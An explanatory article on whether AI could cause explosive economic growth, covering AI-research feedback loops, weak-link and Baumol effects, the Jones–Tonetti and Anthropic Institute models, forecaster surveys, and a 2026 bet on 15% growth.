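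Ord expects progress to go through several phases if each generation improves AI by a fixed proportion. Progress starts at the steady rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, each generation takes less time to develop and growth accelerates. When development time can fall no further, growth settles at a much faster but steady rate, until AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. On this account, growth would accelerate only temporarily, and a forecast of a singularity within six years is best read as a forecast of very fast growth by then.

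Progress could be fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

The same analysis implies that an explosion would be harder to recognise from early data. Suppose an AI system's measured ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, growth would be superexponential but would not reach a singularity. Real measurements are also noisy, so they could not reliably distinguish returns slightly below 1 from returns slightly above 1.

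### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the software loop as it was in 2026. Under their condition, AI progress would keep accelerating without additional chips or people if

returns to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better software > 1

One analysis estimates the returns to research at about 1, since the efficiency of AI software and the effort going into AI research have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests. The index rises by about 4.5 points when software efficiency doubles, assuming that better software helps as much as more computing power.

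With returns of 1, research effort must double every time efficiency doubles. Spread over 4.5 points, that is about 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to raise research productivity by about 15% over the older model for the loop to sustain itself.

The estimated productivity gain is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, while reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. At 9%, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half, so the feedback loop slows down unless companies keep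 adding chips and people.

Both numbers are very uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. If human work accounts for a third of research effort, in line with an estimate of salaries' share of model development costs, the gain is closer to 3% per point. The threshold may also be too high, which could change the conclusion. Estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold for the main training stage of small models to tenfold for all stages of development together. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while research effort tripled, returns are about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%.

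The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and later gains were probably larger than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but that it was getting stronger and could cross the threshold in the near future. This is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which describes what happens after full automation. Basil Halperin is an author of both papers.

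Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for the wider economy at first. AI learns most easily from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster or proving a theorem. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such tasks is more likely in the near term than one covering most economically useful work. AI could become very good at improving AI software while improving only slowly at running a business or caring for patients. Progress on the narrow tasks might later spread to other work, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

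### Evidence from the laboratories

If AI were already driving an acceleration, it should show up first at the companies that build AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The article also reports that Google's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

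The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is compatible with the October finding, because research effort has to keep rising to maintain the same rate of progress as ideas get harder to find. AI could be providing much of that extra effort without speeding up progress.

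Estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work vary widely. The estimates in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues and from the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Source of the estimate | Kind of work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Study by METR, which evaluates AI systems | Coding | 1.04–1.2 times |
| METR survey | Technical work | 1.4–2 times |
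| Ryan Greenblatt, AI researcher | AI research labour | 1.7 times |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Coding | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Work at Anthropic | 4 times |

METR thinks its study understated the effect, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The surveys probably overstate it, since people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. A speed-up of around 2, Kokotajlo's central estimate, is a reasonable middle value.

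Such a speed-up would have little effect on the pace of AI progress. If people's work makes up a third of research effort, doubling its productivity raises total effort by 26%. With a = 0.5, progress would then be only 12% faster. Even quadrupling productivity would make progress only 26% faster. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in a company's records, so Google's finding is stronger evidence against a large acceleration than against a modest one.

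In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the group's forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That estimate suggests AI is adding to research effort, but a one-time productivity gain could also speed up a laboratory. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of AI would have to add enough effort to outweigh the increasing difficulty of making further improvements.

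Companies hold most of the data that could distinguish these cases. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord suggests governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

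## Why slow tasks and scarce inputs could hold growth down

Most products depend on many tasks, and a company that speeds up some of them still has to wait for the rest. A drug company with AI chemists still needs patients for its trials, and a builder with instant blueprints still needs somebody to lay the pipes. These slow tasks are the weak links that limit total output. Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea. According to the blog Conversable Economist, part of his inspiration was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle.

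Weak links are the main reason why many economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI.

### How much depends on the last tasks

Suppose a workshop makes one product at a time in ten one-hour steps. If machines do five of the steps instantly, a product takes five hours instead of ten, so output doubles. If the displaced workers join the remaining steps and make them go twice as fast, a product takes two and a half hours, and output quadruples. If machines do nine of the ten steps, output rises tenfold if the displaced workers leave and 100-fold if they all help with the last step.

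This workshop has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. More generally, if a share b of tasks becomes free and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − b))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) if the displaced workers leave

(1 ÷ (1 − b))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) if they move to the remaining tasks

The table shows what this would mean for growth if the change took 15 years.

| Tasks that become free | Displaced workers | Output multiplies by | Growth per year |
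|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Leave | 2 | 4.7% |
| 50% | Move to remaining tasks | 4 | 9.7% |
| 90% | Leave | 10 | 16.6% |
| 90% | Move to remaining tasks | 100 | 36% |

Only the last row counts as explosive growth, and even that row would not if the change took 30 years. The last few tasks also matter more than all the others, because raising the share of tasks that are free from 90% to 99% would multiply output by another 100 if the workers moved.

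In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest checking a forecast by deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Even becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year.

The gain is also smaller when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is lower. If workers move to the remaining tasks, making 90% of tasks free raises output 27-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 18-fold at 0.2.

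Tasks are hard to count, so Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also do the calculation with shares of spending. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of output, or half of what workers earn. Making all cognitive work free would raise output by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 19% at 0.3.

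These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 100% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 48% at 0.3, even without more machinery. Retraining that many people would take years, so the smaller gains above are more relevant to the short run.

### Why cheap goods become a smaller part of the economy

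In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with rapid productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, the clearest case, people ate somewhat better as food became cheaper but spent most of the savings on other things. Services that were hard to improve became a larger part of the economy, so their slow progress held back overall growth more.

Suppose people initially divide their spending equally between two kinds of goods, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Productivity rises by 20% a year for one kind and 1% a year for the other, so overall growth starts at about 10.5%. After 27 years, the price of the fast-improving goods relative to the others has fallen to a hundredth of its starting level. The relative quantity people buy has risen only tenfold, so relative spending on these goods has fallen to a tenth of its starting level. They now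 make up 9% of spending, and overall growth has fallen to 2.7%. It keeps falling towards 1%, even though productivity for the fast-improving goods still rises by 20% a year.

Computers have followed a similar pattern. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. The amount of computing has grown greatly, but its price has fallen even faster.

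*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines Baumol's observation with a model of automation in which either workers or machines perform each task. In the model, the machines' share of income rises when machines take over another task and falls as machines become more plentiful and their products cheaper.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, these forces can balance. In one simulation, growth settles at about 2% a year. Machines eventually do almost every task but account for only about a third of all income. Workers crowd into the few remaining tasks and earn the other two-thirds, because those tasks are essential and expensive. This could explain why automation neither accelerated growth nor eliminated labour's share of income during the 20th century.

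The same reasoning applies to research. If some research tasks still need people, the number of researchers limits how quickly new ideas are produced, however cheap the other tasks become. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth can still explode if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

These results all require an elasticity below 1. At exactly 1, people spend the same share of their income on a good however cheap it becomes, so the fast-improving part of the economy keeps its share of spending. Aghion and colleagues show that in that case output could reach infinity in finite time with only half of the tasks in production and research automated, if new ideas raise output strongly enough. Estimates of how easily machines can replace workers are almost always below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies, and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

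### What past automation implies about AI

Jones and Tonetti used American data since 1950 to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth, then projected the results forward. They have released several versions of the paper, and the numbers have changed since the January 2026 version, which was labeled "very preliminary".

Government statistics record output, wages and capital, but not which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector they studied, all of which people could in principle do. They also used it to estimate how much of each task machines were doing in different decades. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and four-fifths in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over nearly 2% of the remaining tasks.

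Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with the official data and found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. People hardly improved at all. For example, without a computer, a college graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950. Most growth therefore came from handing tasks over to machines, which improve quickly. That is why they estimate that, without further automation after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth (in the March version) or essentially all of it (in the January version).

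These results are sensitive to their assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls from 87% to 57%. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

For their projections, they added a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In the January version, growth accelerates, but output per person is only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep a few makes little difference for the next 75 years.

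The acceleration is slow even though the feedback is strong. Jones and Tonetti's January slides calculate when output would become infinite:

1 ÷ (0.40 × 0.014) = 178 years

The same formula gave 2.9 years for the accelerating software loop. The feedback is stronger here, with an exponent of 0.40 instead of 0.25, but growth takes generations to become explosive because the economy starts out growing at 1.4% a year, while the software started at 139%.

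The March version uses an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and output is only 13% above trend by 2060. It also includes a much faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. A mid-year version raised growth in the fastest case to 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of the paper. Jones and Tonetti published another version in November.

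The forecast therefore depends mainly on how quickly machines improve outside computing. It differs much more between the ordinary and fast cases than between versions, and historical data cannot show which case better describes AI.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas think that AI is already becoming far more capable and will continue to do so. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet on a related prediction. They argue that double-digit growth, which is still well short of explosive growth, would require five conditions to hold together:

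1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the additional output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Baumol's effect is the main reason spending on automated goods might not stay high. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", which are services that customers value partly for the relationship with another person. If people spend more and more of their income on such things, rapid progress elsewhere adds less and less to total output.

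Weak demand could hold growth down. The simple growth formula g = sA − d leaves this out because it assumes that companies invest everything people save, but a company builds a factory only if it expects customers. If AI eliminated many people's wages and most of the gains went to people who already had what they wanted, companies might have little reason to expand. Government payments could replace some of the lost spending, and companies racing to build AI and robots would also create demand. Weak demand is therefore more likely to slow the transition than to limit growth permanently.

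Weak links also make cyber incidents dangerous, because damage to an essential task can lower output far more than an improvement in the same task would raise it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from Jones and Tonetti's work. If tasks worth 1% of output become ten times as productive, total output rises by less than 1%. If they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68%. The fall is this large because the example implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only about 0.2. At 0.5, output would fall by about 8%.

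Neely gives two real cases from November 2026. A new router at one radio site in Arkansas overloaded the national aviation network and stopped departures across the United States. A few days later, the system that calculates weight distribution on Delta's aircraft failed, delaying more than 1,000 flights while crews used manual workarounds. Neither case involved an attack, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that somebody could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Frequent failures of this kind would lower output directly and make companies more reluctant to hand essential tasks to AI.

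The claim that double-digit growth needs all five conditions is probably too strong, because explosive improvement in technology does not seem necessary. In the workshop example, growth of 36% a year comes entirely from automating existing tasks, and Binder's estimates of how fast robots and factories could multiply use 2017 production methods.

The five conditions are also closely related. If each had a 60% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only 8%. But an AI that could do any job could also do research, so rapid automation of work and of research would probably arrive together. The chance that all five hold could then be much higher than the product of their separate chances.

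### Land, energy, rules and human company

Even if machines could do every task, the economy would still need things that nobody can produce quickly. Conversable Economist reports Jones's point that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that people who make this objection rarely calculate how much growth such limits would allow.

A rough calculation is possible. Suppose land and other fixed resources receive 5% of income, the share Trammell and Korinek used, and everything else becomes unlimited. The weak-link formula gives a maximum for total output:

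| Elasticity | Maximum output, relative to today | Years to get there at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 times | 11 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 5 |

Growth would slow well before output reached its maximum. But at an elasticity of 0.5, the economy could grow explosively for several years first, and even a tenfold increase in output would transform it. The limit would also rise if people learned to use land more efficiently, such as by building taller or growing food indoors. Fixed resources are therefore stronger evidence that explosive growth must end than that it cannot start.

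Energy and materials differ from land because people can produce more of them. Binder's estimates suggest that expanding their supply would delay explosive growth by several years rather than prevent it. But those estimates cover only the early years of expansion, before the economy grows many times larger and runs short of good mines or sites for power stations.

Regulation could cause longer delays. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years however quickly AI discovers the drug. Construction projects wait for permits, and licensing laws could reserve medical or legal work for people even if AI did it better. Organisations also need time to change how they work, and Jones includes political and organisational change among the possible weak links.

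Unlike a shortage of land, a legal limit lasts only as long as governments keep it. Erdil and Besiroglu weigh regulation against the strong incentives to develop and use advanced AI and the falling cost of training it. Those incentives would grow with the output a country lost by keeping its rules. Governments might still accept that loss, particularly if AI caused serious accidents or put many voters out of work.

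Some people will also prefer human service. How much this limits growth depends on whether they keep that preference at any price. In Hanson's model, the preference slows growth, but growth is still explosive because the elasticity of substitution between human services and other goods is 1, so human services keep a constant share of spending. If the elasticity is below 1, their share keeps rising as everything else becomes cheaper, and the number of people who can provide them eventually limits growth.

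Jones and Tonetti list several tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and playing professional sports. People may keep some of these jobs because customers prefer a human, and others because machines can't yet do them well. Spectators may want to watch human athletes however well robots play, but somebody who needs new wiring mainly wants the lights to work. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who predict a lasting preference for human service are not imagining AI that is really good at the job. Someone in care who dislikes today's chatbots might feel differently about a patient, attentive machine that was available all night, especially if a human nurse cost far more.

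### How the weak links could disappear

Weak links slow growth in the models of Aghion and colleagues and of Jones and Tonetti, but growth becomes explosive in both if machines can do every task, because human labour is then no longer a weak link. Economists who emphasise weak links therefore agree with much of the theory behind explosive growth, and disagree with its proponents mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks. Jones expects the largest gains to arrive late, because machines have to take over the vast majority of the weak links first.

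Growth can also be explosive before automation is complete, if automation proceeds quickly enough. Suppose machines are plentiful enough to make each automated task practically free, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year, slightly more than the historical rate, gives growth of about 4% a year. Automating 12% a year gives growth of 30%. At an elasticity of 0.3, 30% growth would require automating about 17% a year.

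Automation would thus have to proceed six to ten times as fast as it has since 1950. If it did so for 15 years at an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise about 50-fold, even though people would still be doing about a seventh of the tasks at the end. Getting enough machines and moving that many workers would be difficult. Still, the calculation shows that a few hard-to-automate tasks do not rule out a long period of explosive growth.

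The historical rate may also be a poor guide to AI. Bayesian Investor argues that earlier machines did particular jobs, while AI systems can increasingly apply what they learn in one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, which is too early to show much effect from such systems. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy rather than human labour.

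The evidence for this view is much stronger for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's measurements, which show AI completing increasingly long tasks, and on similar progress in other tests of cognitive work. Extending that trend to caring for patients or wiring buildings assumes that the remaining difficulties with robots are ordinary engineering problems. Demonstrations of dexterous robots give this assumption some support, but a robot that does a task once in a laboratory may not do it reliably in millions of homes.

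Income data could eventually help show whether AI is beginning to overcome the weak links. If it is, AI would take over new tasks faster than its existing work became cheaper. The share of income going to computers and robots should then start to rise, reversing the decline in information technology's share since 2000.

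## What models and forecasters expect, in numbers

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to 30 points or more. Part of the gap arises because some forecasters have in mind a 2023 chatbot and others a machine that can do any job. But forecasters also disagree about how the same AI would affect the economy, and a 2026 survey suggests that this disagreement explains more of the gap.

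### Early estimates

Many economists start from Hulten's theorem, a rule for small improvements. If a task accounts for 5% of spending and becomes 20% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 1% more productive. To forecast AI's effect, economists estimate which tasks it can help with, how widely people will use it and how much it will save, then add up the results.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu concluded that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. He thought most of the tasks that AI could affect were low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the difference to their inputs,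 since both estimates use the same formula. Over ten years, productivity would rise by 0.7% on Acemoglu's estimate and by 5% to 14% on Aghion and Bunel's.

Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low forecasts of this kind consider only models like GPT-4, from 2023, and not their successors. The formula is still useful because economists can put in the abilities of future AI instead.

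### The Anthropic Institute's model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September. Anton Korinek works for Anthropic, and Charles Jones is the economist behind much of the work on weak links. Anthropic benefits from high expectations of AI, which help it attract customers and investors, and some of the model's data come from conversations with its product, Claude. But the equations and inputs are public, and Anthropic's online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers try their own assumptions.

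The model turns AI ability into productivity in one line:

productivity gain ≈ labour share × share of work AI can do × share of that work people give it × gain per task

In the middle scenario for 2030, AI can do 30% of the work that people did in 2024, measured by wages. People use it for 40% of that, so AI does 12% of all work. The gain per task is 0.45 in natural logarithms, or 57%. Wages make up 60% of national income, so the formula gives

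0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. Output rises by more than this because automated work needs computers and other equipment. The return on capital goes up, investors supply more of it, and the capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would have been without AI. The extra capital adds roughly another 5%, and output is 8.3% higher in total.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
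|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people give it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work AI does | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
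| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, output would grow by 2% a year, the labour share would stay at 60% and unemployment at 3.8%.

The labour share falls because the whole wage for an automated task goes to the owners of the machines, even if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

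Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They estimate that AI did about 1.4% of work in mid-2026. Its share would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario, and less than threefold to reach the modest one. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, a prospect he called outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That is almost exactly what the extreme scenario gives, starting from US output of about $29 trillion in 2024.

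Even the extreme scenario falls short of AGI because it leaves out robots and physical work. This omission also limits how long growth could stay at 15%. Office and professional work makes up 62% of all work in the model, so once AI had spread through it, growth would depend on further gains in the same tasks.

The results are sensitive to how much capital investors supply. In the main version, a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%, and in the extreme scenario output is 32% higher than without AI and the average wage is 10% higher. If supply increases by only 1%, output is 21% higher and the average wage is 9% lower. If investors supply as much capital as anyone wants at today's return, output is 43% higher and the average wage is 30% higher.

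The model leaves out the risk of weak demand, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, and allows almost no acceleration from automated research. The first omission could make its growth estimates too high, and the second could make them too low. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, because physical tasks limit research and new ideas do not lead to further automation. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a likely lower bound.

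They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do, how much people would use it, and how much time it would save. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% a year by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3% to 10%.

### Models of an economy run by AI agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can make as many copies as their computers can run. Sytsma ran the model many times with different inputs because nobody knows the right values for many of them.

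On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its economy was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few extreme runs raised these averages a lot, including some in which Agent World became thousands of times larger or more. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points a year, which would make Agent World's economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

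The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support and how much the economy invested in computing. Growth became explosive only when agents made up nearly all of the research workforce. Where their share was at least 90%, annual growth by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs little, so he treats his results as an upper bound on the benefits of choosing agents over tools.

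Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model in which spending on chips and research makes AI more capable, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Expanding quickly is expensive, which limits how fast this loop can accelerate. Users set how much AI and human labor depend on each other, the returns to research, how efficient hardware can get, and how much computing full automation requires. Epoch AI offers GATE as a way to explore possible paths, so the growth rates it produces depend on the user's settings and are not Epoch AI's forecasts.

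Models that assume full AGI usually predict faster growth. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI while wages collapse.

### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked five groups for predictions: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the general public. About 560 people took part, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

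Participants read three scenarios for what AI might do by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, it is a capable assistant. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants estimated how likely each scenario was, then forecast growth in each one and overall.

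The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would be growing by 2.5% a year in 2030, which is above the 2% typical of government and private forecasts but far from transformative. Participants forecast this without expecting AI to stall. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, though only 14% to rapid progress.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, while AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%. About 80% of each group thought the world would look much the same at the end of 2030 as in 2026, according to *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026).

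In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists mostly pointed to weak links, such as the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. They also noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics. Some added that the rapid scenario might lower output, through war or social unrest, or because many people stopped working.

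People who build AI often give much higher numbers in public. Moll and Imas list several. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would require growth of only 15% a year. Moll and Imas's own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5% a year, about twice the usual American rate.

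### The estimates side by side

A plus sign in the table marks growth on top of what would happen without AI. The other figures are for total growth.

| Source | Date | Horizon | Assumed AI ability | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | Existing tools, useful for few tasks | +0.07 points (productivity) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 10 years | Existing tools, more widely useful | +0.5 to 1.3 points (productivity) |
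| Karger and colleagues, all groups | March 2026 | 2030 | Whatever each person expects | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | March 2026 | 2030; 2050 | Better than people at most tasks, including physical ones | 3.3%; 3.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | March 2026 | 2030; 2050 | The same | 3.7%; 5.3% |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10–15 years | Rapidly rising | 4–5% |
| Sytsma, Agent World | 2025 | 2025–2045 | Any job, with unlimited copying | 4–6% on average |
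| Korinek and colleagues, modest | September 2026 | 2030 | Does 4% of work, none of it physical | 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | September 2026 | 2030 | Does 12% of work, none of it physical | 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | September 2026 | 2030 | Does 30% of work, none of it physical | 15.4% |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Not given | Advanced AI | 10–15% |
| Korinek | 2024 | After AGI | AGI | Over 18% |
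| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | About 10 years | AGI, then far beyond it | 30% or more |

Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner disagree mostly about AI, but the gap between the surveyed economists' forecasts and the extreme scenario comes from different views of economics. The survey's rapid scenario describes more capable AI than the extreme scenario, since it includes physical work, yet the economists expected about a fifth of the extreme scenario's growth in 2030.

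The speed of adoption could explain most of that difference. Suppose AI could do all office and professional work and more than doubled productivity wherever it was used, but people gave it only a tenth of that work, the same share as for the tasks it can do now. The Anthropic Institute's formula would then give a productivity gain of 3%, the same as in its substantial scenario. Somebody can therefore consistently expect extremely capable AI by 2030 and unremarkable growth that year. Slow adoption is a less plausible explanation for the forecast of 3.5% for 2050, because companies would have had 20 years to adopt AI that was already as cheap and reliable as a person. That forecast requires lasting weak links, or governments and customers that keep people in their jobs.

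### Why the two groups disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham collected many of these predictions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Among the economists, Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add 1.5% a year to growth. Cunningham argued that the groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

Karger and colleagues measured the sources of variation in growth forecasts for 2030. According to figures quoted by Bayesian Investor, disagreement about the probability of each AI scenario accounted for 0.3% of the variation, and disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16.1%. The rest was uncertainty within people's own forecasts. On this evidence, convincing an economist that AI will improve rapidly would do little to change their growth forecast.

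The test probably understates disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI capability, so one participant might picture a very good assistant with a robot body while another pictures a machine that outthinks every scientist. If they gave different growth rates, the method would count the difference as a disagreement about economics.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a sceptic of sudden change, reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause. Suppose an economist, impressed by a century of steady growth, gives explosive growth a 1% chance, and an AI researcher gives it 30%. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if explosive growth is coming. Updating correctly moves the economist to about 5% and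 the researcher to about 68%. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between them grows from 29 percentage points to about 63.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 several people bet on whether AI will drive explosive economic growth, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

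MacAskill's side wins the bet if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bet uses figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that measures output, and settles as soon as one of its releases meets the condition. If none does by the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, Moll's side wins. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and if MacAskill wins, his winnings go to charity.

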